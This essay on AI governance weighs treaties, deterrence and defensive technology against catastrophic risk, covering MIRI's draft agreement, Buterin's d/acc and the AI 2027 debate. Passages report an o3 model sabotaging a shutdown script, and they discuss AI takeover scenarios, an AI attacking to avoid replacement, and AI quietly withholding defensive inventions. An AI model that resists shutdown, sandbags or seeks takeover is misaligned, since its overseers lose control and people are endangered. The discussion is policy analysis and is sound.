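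It follows that someone must prevent the act in every country. In the formula for yearly risk, the premises mean that p is high, at least over many years, and d is close to zero.

The conclusion depends on all three premises. If nobody would cause a catastrophe, leaving a country out of the agreement would do no harm. If a defence worked, a careless country would endanger mainly itself.

Nuclear weapons are a case where other countries can withhold what a bomb-maker needs. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) recounts that the American weapons designer Ted Taylor considered one crude bomb so simple to make that he did not want to describe it. But the bomb required plutonium, which is hard to produce. Governments guard their plutonium, and by doing so they can protect the rest of the world from a bomb-maker in a country with hardly any police.

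Bostrom's pathogen would satisfy the premises because malicious small groups would want to use it, its ingredients would be too common to control, and it would kill billions before anyone could respond. But Bostrom also says that a vulnerability closes when protection becomes good and cheap enough, so in his view the lack of a defence may be temporary.

With superintelligence, somebody would cause a catastrophe through ambition or error. Bostrom groups a race to build superintelligence with the "safe first strike" scenario, because the leading developer may have to choose between launching an unsafe system and letting a more reckless rival overtake it. Yudkowsky and Soares are confident that no defence would work, but they think the means to build superintelligence can be withheld, at least for now. Their proposed ban could work only because AI chips are scarce enough to collect and supervise.

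Kraus thinks Yudkowsky and Soares have not shown that people would lose to a superintelligence. He argues that intelligence is not the same as power, and that AI companies and biological laboratories could tighten their security so that a hostile system had fewer ways to act. By the time a superintelligence exists, billions of other capable AI agents could also exist to oppose it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody would know how to keep those agents on humanity's side. Kraus considers the question open, and adds that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high. A small chance is a good reason to reduce the danger, but it does not show that leaving one country uncovered would be fatal.

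### Doubts about the danger

The economist Robin Hanson questions whether small groups are becoming more destructive. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2018 blog post, he writes that he has yet to see a data series showing such a trend for guns, bombs, germs, hacking or anything similar. He quotes Anders Sandberg, a researcher who plotted an index of weapon lethality through history. Sandberg found that the index rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb, but that an AK-47 and a nuclear weapon were about equally lethal per dollar, and that the heavier weapons need large support teams.

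Hanson's data are evidence against a steady trend toward easy nukes, but they can't rule out a sudden discovery. Nielsen gives the example of Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, knew explosives well, and predicted that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nothing in the history of explosives would have given him reason to expect otherwise. But the possibility of a sudden discovery could be used to defend Bostrom's hypothesis against almost any evidence. Nielsen accepts that nobody can test the hypothesis in the usual way, since it concerns every technology that people might ever invent. He contrasts it with a Friendly World Hypothesis, under which such ruinous capabilities are extremely unlikely ever to appear, and he sees a continuum of positions between the two. Hanson's data also have little bearing on the danger that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, which comes from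 some of the world's largest companies.

Hanson also worries that policy designed around extreme cases tends to be bad. Some unlikely disasters are reasons for more governance and others for less, and nobody has a good way to weigh them against each other. He objects in particular to Bostrom's decision to say almost nothing about what could go wrong with stronger governance.

Another objection accepts that black balls may exist but denies that defences must fail. Nielsen points out that a thing's danger depends on its surroundings. Fire does less harm in a city with fire-resistant buildings and a fire brigade, as does a virus among people who are immune to it. Defenders of Enlightenment values, by which they mean political liberty and technological progress, conclude that the world should invent faster. Suppose ten inventions are still to come, one of them a deadly danger and another its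 antidote. If they arrive one at a time in random order, the danger comes before the antidote half the time. If faster invention brings them in two random batches of five, the danger comes in the first batch and the antidote in the second only 28 per cent of the time. Others would be more selective. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, wants to speed up defensive technology in particular.

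The calculation assumes that every danger has an antidote, which nobody has shown. It also treats an antidote as effective from the day somebody invents it. A vaccine, unlike a pathogen, has to be tested, manufactured and distributed. If a technology could kill everyone on its first use, only defences already in place would help.

The same critics rightly point out that law-abiding countries are more likely to obey bans than hostile ones. A ban on enriching uranium with lasers, for example, might stop power companies without stopping secret weapons programmes. But this is an objection to bans that only willing countries obey, and someone who thinks every country must be covered would agree with it.

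### When the remedy is a catastrophe

A world government able to watch everyone could cause the kind of disaster it was meant to prevent. Critics of Bostrom's remedy note that many of the deadliest events in history were governments killing or starving their own people. A global surveillance state would have reasons to crush dissent, hold back any technology that threatened its power and keep the most dangerous weapons for itself, and its victims would have no foreign country to flee to.

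Bostrom concedes that a world government would be a single point of failure, and that a surveillance system built for emergencies could end up in the hands of a tyrant. He suggests designing such a system so that several independent parties must consent before it can operate. Nielsen would be extremely hesitant to accept Bostrom's regime, but he asks whether people could design "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect catastrophic threats while guaranteeing freedoms at least as good as today's. He thinks there is plenty of room to improve on existing systems, few of which have had much outside oversight, but he does not have a design.

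Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of devastation this century is 20 per cent, and that worldwide surveillance would cut it to 5 per cent but might produce an equally bad tyranny. If the chance of tyranny is 10 per cent, the combined risk is 14.5 per cent, and surveillance is worth having on this measure alone. If the chance of tyranny is 20 per cent, the combined risk rises to 24 per cent, and the world would be safer without surveillance. The risks with and without surveillance are equal when the chance of tyranny is just under 16 per cent. Nobody can estimate these chances well enough to say whether surveillance would make the world safer.

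In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Ćirković adds that oppression may create new attackers. He names this effect after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. The novel is weak evidence for the claim, and on Bostrom's assumptions, doubling the number of attackers would raise the risk by only about 5 or 10 per cent. Ćirković's other proposal, that researchers map possible technologies in advance and identify the dangerous ones, may be more useful. It could let governments control a few fields of research instead of watching everybody.

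Military enforcement could start a nuclear war if the target has nuclear weapons. Some critics add that an AI already plotting against humanity might want such a war, if its own hardware could survive, because the war would end the cooperation that was holding it back. They also think it would be wrong to bomb a poor country for building a medical AI forbidden by a treaty it never signed. Yudkowsky replies that clear warnings would make the use of force predictable, so countries could avoid it. But he also suggests that Hitler in 1939 and Saddam Hussein in 1990 went to war partly because they misread diplomatic warnings.

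Whether the risk is worth taking depends mostly on how likely the data centre is to produce an uncontrollable superintelligence. If that is almost certain, a 10 per cent chance of nuclear war is the smaller danger, but if the odds are one in a thousand, the strike is probably the greater danger to human life. A coalition whose members disagreed about the odds would struggle to make a credible threat.

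### Every country, or every country with the means

Both arguments require that nobody be able to carry out the dangerous act on any country's territory, whether or not its government has consented. Bostrom says his hypothesis would be satisfied by one superpower dominant enough to impose safety measures on everybody else. Yudkowsky and Soares would enforce their ban against countries that had rejected it.

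The number of countries that must be covered depends on the danger. If a small team could make a pathogen with common equipment, it could do so in nearly every country, so nearly every government would need effective policing. Building superintelligence would currently take very large numbers of specialised chips, which few countries have and fewer can make. A government without any of these chips has nothing to shut down, so a coalition treaty could be limited to the countries that control the supply.

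Such a treaty could not ignore other countries, because a developer could take its chips to a country like Tavaria, which has four inspectors. The countries that make and hold the chips would have to account for them wherever they went, and any country that received them would have to admit inspectors. The list would also need revision. If developers learned to train a superintelligence with a hundredth of the chips, many countries that previously had too few chips to matter would need inspectors too.

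## The view that a coalition of key countries is enough

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares also work, have drafted a treaty to halt progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to build it safely. They propose that the United States and China lead the coalition. They say the halt has to extend to all countries, but the MIRI Technical Governance Team argues in a post defending the draft that the treaty can work before every country has joined.

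The two claims are compatible because the coalition would treat members and non-members differently. Members would restrain their own developers, deny non-members chips and expertise, and, as a last resort, disable non-members' data centres. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing about the rest of the world, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Most of the delay the coalition hopes to gain therefore depends on what it does about non-members.

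### How the MIRI agreement would work

The agreement starts with chips, because training a leading AI system takes thousands of expensive, specialised ones. Within 120 days, each member would have to find every cluster on its territory with more computing power than 16 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip), declare it and open it to monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would own that many. Large data centres could stay where they were and remain privately owned, but owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a larger facility and use them remotely.

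Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Companies could keep running their existing models. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the banned level, so they exempt smaller clusters.

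Under the export controls, members would refuse by default to sell non-parties AI chips or the machines for making them, and inspectors would track each new chip from the factory to a declared data centre. Members could normally buy chips from one another, but buying chipmaking machines would require the consent of both the United States and China, since a country might join, build up a chip industry and then leave. Non-parties could still rent members' chips over the internet, under the same monitoring as everyone else.

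Better algorithms could let developers do more with fewer chips, so the agreement would also ban research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Members and their citizens could not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish such research anywhere, and a scientist who moved to a country outside the agreement to continue it would risk arrest. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. The coalition would pay former AI developers to take up safer research, which would also make them more expensive for a rogue state to hire.

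Inspectors would use cameras, power measurements and repeat runs of declared work to check what the declared chips were doing. Training requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables could prevent large-scale training in a data centre while still letting it serve customers. If somebody raised a credible concern about an undeclared site, inspectors could demand access within 24 hours. The United States and China would also keep spying on each other, because neither would take the other's word. These two countries would initially be the only members of the coalition's governing council, which approves challenge inspections and acts by consensus, so the detailed rules would have to stop either one from blocking an inspection of itself.

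To attract members, the coalition would offer supervised computing power for socially useful work, and richer members would help poorer ones pay for monitoring. Countries that stayed out would lose access to chips and face import bans on their AI services. If anyone, member or not, made credible moves toward superintelligence, the coalition would impose sanctions, then launch cyberattacks on the project, then seize or disable its hardware or, in extreme cases, destroy it.

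A country that wanted to leave the coalition would have to spend twelve months helping to neutralise its chip clusters and anything else it could use to build a superintelligence. The coalition could still act against it afterward. These terms go further than Heal and Kunreuther's minimum critical coalition, which brings others in only by changing their incentives.

### What non-parties could still do

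The MIRI team gives its own list of ways in which non-parties could undermine the agreement:

- They could try to build a superintelligence, perhaps in a dash to finish before anyone could stop them. Members who doubted that they could stop the project might then abandon the agreement and race too.
- They could improve algorithms and chips until smaller clusters became dangerous.
- They could recruit members' AI researchers. The field is small enough that even a few would help a great deal.
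- They could host secret work for a government that had officially joined.
- They could produce a model more capable than any in the coalition, so that merely running it would be more dangerous.
- Their companies could undercut members' companies, which would then lobby against the agreement.
- They would cost money to watch, which might discourage small countries from joining.

The team concedes that "without global coverage, a pause cannot fully eliminate the risk" and that a partial pause slows the most careful developers while the reckless ones continue.

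The remaining risk depends largely on how many chips someone could hide. Scher and colleagues think investigators would easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and would probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect that clusters of fewer than 100 could be quite hard to find. At the speed they assume, 1,000 H100s, worth about $31 million in 2025, would pass the banned level in 12 days. A training run a hundred times that level would take the same chips more than three years, or 10,000 chips about four months. The coalition would therefore have a good chance of catching a project that needed an enormous cluster, but might miss one that needed 1,000 chips and a better algorithm. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how large a run would have to be to produce something dangerous.

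### Deterrence, and the case against racing

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a looser arrangement in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They expect that if one great power tried to dominate the others with superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, first by covert cyberattack and then, if necessary, by bombing its data centres. The threat of sabotage would lead each government to hold back. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They also recommend nonproliferation to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and rogue states. Governments would track AI chips much as they track fissile material, and developers would guard their models against theft and misuse.

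Great powers could deter each other in this way without signing anything. But the threat of sabotage restrains only projects that a rival knows about, fears and can reach. It would not prevent an accident in a laboratory whose work had seemed harmless. Sabotage could also start a war. Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's AI chips, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into a war.

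In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a country that raced to build a superintelligence would defeat its own purpose. They accept, for the sake of argument, the two assumptions behind the case for an American race: that the first country to build a superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act to survive. They derive three dangers from these assumptions, without taking a position on how likely people are to lose control of a superintelligence.

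1. A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have good reason to attack before the project was finished. The racer could avoid this danger only if its rivals did not see what was at stake, if it kept the project secret, or if its rivals thought they could win. In the last case, the racer could not be sure of winning either.
2. An AI capable of defeating the armed forces of a great power could also defeat the country that built it, if that country lost control of it. Competition would leave developers less time to prevent this.
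3. Even an obedient superintelligence would give the people who commanded it so much power that American democracy might not survive.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that governments face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers mutual restraint to a race but will race if it expects the other to. Suppose, with invented figures, that a government values mutual restraint at 10, racing alone at 6, a race by both sides at 3 and holding back alone at 0. It does better to hold back if it thinks its rival is more than about 43 per cent likely to do the same, and inspections can raise its confidence to that level. But if it valued racing alone at 12, it would do better to race whatever it expected of its rival, and inspections alone would not change its mind. In effect, they are arguing that no informed government should prefer racing alone to mutual restraint. They add that if AI improved military power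 only gradually, other countries could keep up, and the case for racing would lose its main premise.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. The table compares the countries that the three main plans depend on.

| Plan | What would hold countries back | Countries it cannot do without |
|---|---|---|
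| The MIRI agreement | Limits on chips, training and research, backed by inspections and force | The United States and China, the main chip suppliers (especially Taiwan and the Netherlands), and any other country with very many AI chips |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Fear of sabotage among great powers, and controls on chips and models for everyone else | The United States and at least one rival able to sabotage it, most obviously China, with chip suppliers needed for the controls |
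| *The Manhattan Trap* | A verified agreement not to start a superintelligence project | The United States and China |

Taiwan is an awkward member for any coalition that includes China, which claims the island as its territory. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangement. Taiwan does not belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors under an agreement that includes the United States.

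### What the nuclear treaty stopped, slowed and failed to stop

The MIRI team wants its agreement to achieve at least as much adherence as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970 and has 191 parties. The treaty let five nuclear powers keep their weapons, and the other parties promised not to acquire any. International inspectors now monitor more than 700 nuclear facilities.

Several countries have given up nuclear weapons or programmes to build them. South Africa dismantled six bombs and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan returned the Soviet weapons on their territory to Russia and joined as well. The treaty was not the only cause, since South Korea and Taiwan ended their weapons programmes under pressure from the United States, which they depended on for their security. MIRI's coalition would have similar leverage, because most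 countries with many advanced chips depend heavily on trade with the United States, China or both.

Iran belongs to the treaty, but the MIRI team says it is trying to build nuclear weapons anyway, which its government denies. Sanctions, sabotage and air strikes have delayed Iran's nuclear programme, but they have not settled whether it will get a weapon. In November 2026, Donald Trump was still telling Xi Jinping that they shared an interest in preventing that, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. A coalition that relied on this kind of enforcement would have to keep it up for as long as the danger lasted.

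The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty failed to stop four countries from getting nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. The treaty requires three months' notice from a country that wants to leave, and it does not require the country to give up what it built as a member. MIRI's withdrawal terms would close that gap on paper, but other members would have to enforce them against a government that had already decided to defy them. North Korea kept its bombs despite severe sanctions from most of the world.

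North Korea tested a nuclear weapon 21 years after joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If a coalition could hold back the most determined government's AI program for as long, researchers might have time to learn how to control a superintelligence. But AI would probably be harder to hold back than nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train an AI of a given ability has fallen by about two-thirds every year, and the facilities needed to make plutonium did not shrink that fast.

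### The case against AI arms control

Michaela Dodge, of the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, and Michael Hochberg, a physicist who has founded four semiconductor companies, believe that any such agreement would leave the United States worse off. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), they argue that the American legal system would enforce a treaty against American companies, while in China, the other main signatory, the Communist Party would make sure that nobody obeyed. China is also behind in its leading models and the hardware to run them, so it would gain from slowing everyone down while it caught up.

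They think inspections could not correct this imbalance. In a single day, one model could help a lawyer prepare a case, a fraudster write phishing emails and a biologist design a protein, and nothing an inspector could count would change. (They disclose that Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, wrote most of the section containing this argument, and that they then edited it.) Detection would not be enough either, they argue. The other parties to the Versailles Treaty knew that Germany was violating it but lacked the political will to act. They also argue that the Soviet Union persistently cheated on arms control, while American institutions kept the United States honest.

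MIRI's own premises strengthen this argument. If a single hidden project could decide the future, China would need to cheat successfully only once, and the United States would meanwhile have given up its lead. Dodge and Hochberg would prefer to deny China, Russia, Iran and North Korea advanced chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access and skilled people, while American and allied companies developed AI as fast as possible.

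The versatile model example is a good objection to a treaty on how people use AI, but the MIRI agreement mainly restricts training. Its inspectors would count chips, examine the connections between them and check what computations the chips had run, which is easier than judging what somebody means to do with a finished model. Dodge and Hochberg say that computing power is not "amenable to inspections or ceilings", yet their plan requires governments to keep chips, including those already sold, out of hostile hands. If customs officers can do that, inspectors inside a data centre should be able to count the chips there. The smuggling they describe is a problem for both plans. In 2025, for instance, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. Dodge and Hochberg's objection is stronger against MIRI's research ban, because a small team can improve an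 algorithm without a large data centre.

Arms control with Moscow also has a better record than they acknowledge. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles, and the treaty provided for thirteen years of inspections at former missile factories. The United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of developing a missile that the treaty banned. The treaty shows that an agreement between distrustful rivals can work for decades and then fail. That might be long enough for a pause in AI development, but it would not make the pause permanent.

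Dodge and Hochberg's alternative also does not address the danger that most worries MIRI. They report an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script that would have shut it down in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when the researchers had told it to allow the shutdown. They take such results as a reason to stop advanced AI from spreading. But they do not explain how building stronger systems sooner would help the United States control them, and Katzke and Futerman's second danger applies to the winner of a race.

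None of this refutes the Versailles example. Better inspections would have told France and Britain little they did not already know. The members of an AI coalition would enforce its rules only if they feared superintelligence more than a confrontation with the violator. If China's or America's leaders see superintelligence mainly as a prize, Dodge and Hochberg are probably right about how they would behave.

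### Where governments stand

The dialogue and incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 suggest that both governments see some danger. Berkowitz points out that nobody has said which incidents would call for a warning. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, said in *US, China plan AI incident channel*, a report by the American state broadcaster VOA, that one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models had already broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during what was supposed to be a safety exercise. Triolo added that both governments would first have to require their major AI companies to report serious incidents, which no American federal law does.

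Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, has described a broader agenda. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that he suggested discussing uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. In November he said the two countries expected to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry welcomed the dialogue but wants the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI. Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation".

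Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision made with AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But none of the written statements released after the talks include this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The agreement also would not slow the development of more capable systems.

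That same week the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries' data centres. Bessent argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

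MIRI's plan would begin with transparency and confidence-building, so the incident channel could be an early step. But the later steps would require each government to cap training, declare its data centres and let the other's inspectors approve training runs on its soil. The announcements so far contain no such commitments. Katzke and Futerman's plan also needs a verification system. The deterrence that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe needs no treaty, but it would be safer if each side knew what the other would treat as grounds for sabotage, and neither has said this publicly.

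Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said the September summit's limited results might already be close to the most that the relationship could bear. American chip policy is currently much closer to Dodge and Hochberg's plan than to MIRI's. American policy treats China as the main country to keep out, whereas the MIRI agreement would make China a founding member with a veto.

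## The view that a country can largely protect itself

Bessent argues that America's best defence is its lead in AI, but only one country can lead at a time. Vitalik Buterin, the Ethereum founder, proposes a defence that any number of countries could adopt. He wants people to build technology that helps defenders more than attackers, and to spread it widely enough that nobody has to rely on a single protector. He writes about the safety of humanity, and he also supports international limits on AI. But if he is right about how much defence can achieve, careless neighbours are far less dangerous than Bostrom or Yudkowsky thinks.

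### Defensive acceleration

Buterin calls his approach d/acc, where "acc" stands for acceleration. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he gives the "d" several meanings, including defence, decentralisation and "differential", meaning that some technologies should advance faster than others. His model is Switzerland, where the provinces hold much of the power and referendums settle major decisions. He thinks such a decentralised country has survived partly because its mountains make it hard to invade, and he would like technology to give flatter countries a similar advantage.

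He describes four kinds of defence. Physical defence includes missile shields, but he emphasises sturdy infrastructure and tools that let people live without long international supply chains, because he expects broken supply chains to cause most deaths in a nuclear war, not blast and radiation. Biological defence means cleaner indoor air, early detection of outbreaks and vaccines that people around the world can make locally within a month. Cyber defence protects computers. What he calls info-defence helps people deal with scams and falsehoods when they may not agree on who the attacker is.

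Good defences would also give governments less reason to watch and punish people. If software is secure, the police don't have to chase every hacker across borders. Buterin later described this as preferring to armour the sheep rather than hunt down all the wolves. Bostrom's "freedom tag" takes the second approach, and Buterin objects to it in *d/acc* (2025), arguing that central authorities are often the source of the danger. He suspects, for example, that virus research funded by several governments may have caused Covid-19.

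He has never claimed that defence would make anyone completely safe. In 2023 he wrote that many parts of civilisation would survive a pandemic or nuclear war, but that a superintelligent AI which turned against people might leave no survivors, even on Mars. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 8 or 9 per cent.

### The reply to "AI 2027"

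In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published "AI 2027", a scenario in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds superhuman AI within two years. In one of its endings, the United States is too worried about China to slow down, and an AI called Consensus-1 gains control of the world. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities. The weapons spread unnoticed until almost everyone carries them, and then a chemical spray activates them. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors.

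Buterin expects AI to advance more slowly than it does in the AI 2027 scenario. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he mostly sets that doubt aside and disputes the scenario's ending.

1. Kokotajlo and his co-authors have the leading AI gain almost unlimited power while everyone else's defences stay much as they are. Yet they also expect cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. People who could do that could defend themselves much better than they can today.
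2. Cleaner air, constant testing and stronger immune systems might together cut the spread of airborne diseases at least tenfold, on Buterin's rough estimate, and sensors that read the genes of unfamiliar viruses would make a silent pandemic hard to hide. If the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install filters and sensors in buildings.
3. The attack would therefore probably not kill everyone at once. It would still be extremely dangerous. Buterin also admits that these measures would not stop killer drones the size of mosquitoes or mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules), though he doubts that either could bring a sudden, clean victory.
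4. An AI in a powerful position has a lot to lose. If an attack would probably fail even in part, the AI has a strong reason not to try.
5. How easily the leading AI could eliminate everyone else is therefore not fixed. It depends partly on what people build beforehand.

The fourth step lets him argue that defences can deter an attack even if they would probably fail to stop it. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI values its present position at 70, total victory at 100 and a failed attack at 0. It will attack only if its chance of success is above 70 per cent, so defences that lower the chance from 95 to 60 per cent would prevent the attack, even though the AI would probably have won. But if the AI expects its engineers to replace it next month, its present position may be worth only 10, and a 60 per cent chance would be more than enough for it to attack. Terrorists who want to kill as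 many people as possible have even less to lose, and the threat of failure cannot prevent accidents.

### What his preconditions require of other countries

Buterin names three conditions without which such defences would save no more than a small community of enthusiasts:

1. Local authorities, whether human or AI, run physical security, and the attacker does not control all of them.
2. The attacker cannot hack every other country's or city's defences and disable them immediately.
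3. The attacker does not control public information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves.

A government can do much by itself to keep control of its technology local. Buterin warns against every government lazily depending on Palantir, an American company that sells data software to armies and police forces, and recommends locally developed and open-source technology instead. But his argument about deterrence works best if many countries make that choice separately. Suppose ten countries each have a 20 per cent chance of withstanding an attack, and the attack fails if even one of them does. If their defences are independent, the chance that at least one holds is 89 per cent. If all ten bought the same system with the same flaw, their defences would all hold or all fail, and the chance would be 20 per cent. On these assumptions, defence is closer to a best-shot good than a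 weakest-link good, because a neighbour with no defences does not weaken anyone else's.

It is harder for one country to make sure that an attacker can't disable its defences at once, because it probably buys its chips and much of its software abroad. Buterin believes that AI will eventually favour defenders, since developers could use it to find flaws in their programs before releasing them. That requires everyone to have access to good flaw-finding tools, including developers in countries that don't make them. He also wants factories to make critical hardware in ways that outsiders can verify, but a country without chip factories can only ask its suppliers to do this.

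Keeping the public willing to defend itself seems to require the least from foreign governments. Buterin proposes a more fragmented internet and personal AI assistants that run on people's own devices and are loyal to them. He concedes that reaching everyone would be very difficult, and thinks it might be enough to equip politicians, civil servants and some company staff. Kokotajlo replies that in the scenario nobody ever learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. The nearest rival to OpenBrain's AI is Chinese, and he thinks American leaders would not and should not trust an adviser built in China. Most countries have no leading AI developer of their own, so their leaders would have to trust a foreign one.

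### Defence and a treaty

Critics told Buterin that his defences might be possible in fifty years but that superintelligence could arrive in six. He found this the most compelling objection to his first essay and answered it in *d/acc* with two proposals. The milder one is legal liability for harm, which might extend to the owners of equipment that an AI takes over, giving them a reason to secure it. The stronger one is a way to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment. Every industrial AI chip would stop working unless three international bodies, at least one without military ties, approved it each week. They would have to approve every machine or none, which would make it hard for armies to exempt themselves.

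Buterin would settle for 90 to 99 per cent, so he sees no need to force harsh measures on small countries. The scheme would still depend on the countries that design and make the chips, as MIRI's coalition would. He calls both proposals temporary stopgaps, because he expects a laptop to be able to do within five years what takes a supercomputer today. He wants the delay to give people time to build defences.

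Buterin has kept to this view. In November 2026 he backed slower construction of data centres, as Frances (2026) reports in *Crypto Bubble Check*. He reasoned that better algorithms would let today's data centres do in four years what bigger ones could do in two, and that people need the time to "harden the world". Yet he distrusts the politics a treaty would probably require. CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI's Push on AI Safety* describes his worry that large, well-funded campaigns could produce solutions that are "both authoritarian and fragile". He has put about $40 million into secure hardware and similar research, but has not explained who, other than such campaigners, would persuade governments to accept a hardware treaty.

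### Whether the defences would arrive in time

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo reposted Buterin's essay on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, and commented on it passage by passage. He agrees that it is dangerous to build one dominant AI and hope for the best, and that a real attack would be messier than the one in his scenario. But he thinks it is sometimes impossible to protect potential victims directly. His example is murder, which societies deal with by catching murderers because they can't put everyone in body armour. Buterin had used the same example in 2023 to show where his approach stops working, so they disagree mainly about which dangers are like murder. Kokotajlo thinks superintelligence is one of them. He thinks the world might cope with some untrustworthy AIs, but not if they are the most powerful ones.

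Kokotajlo also doubts that strong defences at home would be enough. Even if Consensus-1 couldn't hack France's electricity grid, France would still have to defeat an army of robots and drones built with the combined industry of the United States and China. He accepts that defences could rule out a sudden, total victory, but not that they would stop the AI from winning the war. This weakens the assumption that an attack fails if one country in ten holds out, because a country that survives the first week can deter an attacker only if it can still do it serious harm afterward.

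Yudkowsky, who said he had not yet read the essay, raised a more general doubt about whether defensive AI stays ahead of harmful AI. Some people had developed psychosis after long conversations with chatbots, and he asked why nobody had already built an AI that could talk them out of it. He added that even Covid-19 had not led governments to shut down research that makes viruses more dangerous, let alone invest heavily in defences. His examples show how easily people neglect defences they could have built. Buterin can point to the Covid-19 vaccines, which scientists developed within a year. But the vaccines came after the disaster had begun, and they saved lives because the disease left most people alive to be vaccinated.

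Tom Davidson, another AI researcher, was more hopeful about timing. He thought a defender six months behind would probably be fine, because attackers also need years to build factories and robots. Kokotajlo feared that six months would be too long. Buterin had explained to 80,000 Hours how a small lead might become a large one. The ratio between the leader's power and a rival's stays the same if both grow exponentially at the same rate, but it rises if growth is faster than exponential. For example, if an AI's power takes a year to double, then six months to double again, then three, a developer that started six months before its rival would be 1.4 times as powerful after its first year, twice as powerful after 18 months and 2.8 times as powerful after 21.

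Recent forecasts have made the timing look worse for defenders. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, warned in November 2026 that a swarm of AI systems might try to overthrow a government as early as 2027, and might succeed (Christiano and Wiblin 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). If he is right, a country has time to train people and stockpile supplies, but not to refit its buildings or replace its software. Buterin says his case is stronger the later superintelligence arrives. If it could arrive within a few years, most of his defences would require first slowing AI development worldwide, which no country can do alone.

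### Who would design the defences

Even defences that arrive in time could be faulty. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, objected that in the scenario people would rely on the best AIs to invent the filters, vaccines and secure software, yet all of those AIs belong to one hostile coalition. They could fail to produce an invention that would hinder a takeover, or produce a poor version. More developers might not help, because they would all train their AIs on similar data with similar methods. In the example of the ten countries, this similarity would lower the chance that at least one holds out from 89 per cent back toward 20.

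Davidson doubted that an AI could hold back its work without being noticed. OpenBrain's staff don't want to die, so they could ask the AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and have human experts list their own 50. If the experts had an excellent idea that the AI had missed, that would be some evidence that the AI was holding back, and the staff could train it to stop. He admitted that a company would probably not go to this much trouble, and that it was unclear how much the check would help.

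Kokotajlo replied that the AI could visibly fund many defensive projects and leave out only the ones that would stop it. He expected some employees to find the gaps sinister, but too few to shut it down. Lukas Finnveden, another researcher, argued that pressure from the whole company would make a real difference. Kokotajlo agreed that this was different from the situation he had imagined, in which leaders trusted the AI and a few junior staff didn't. Davidson's check therefore depends on leaders suspecting the AI before they have proof.

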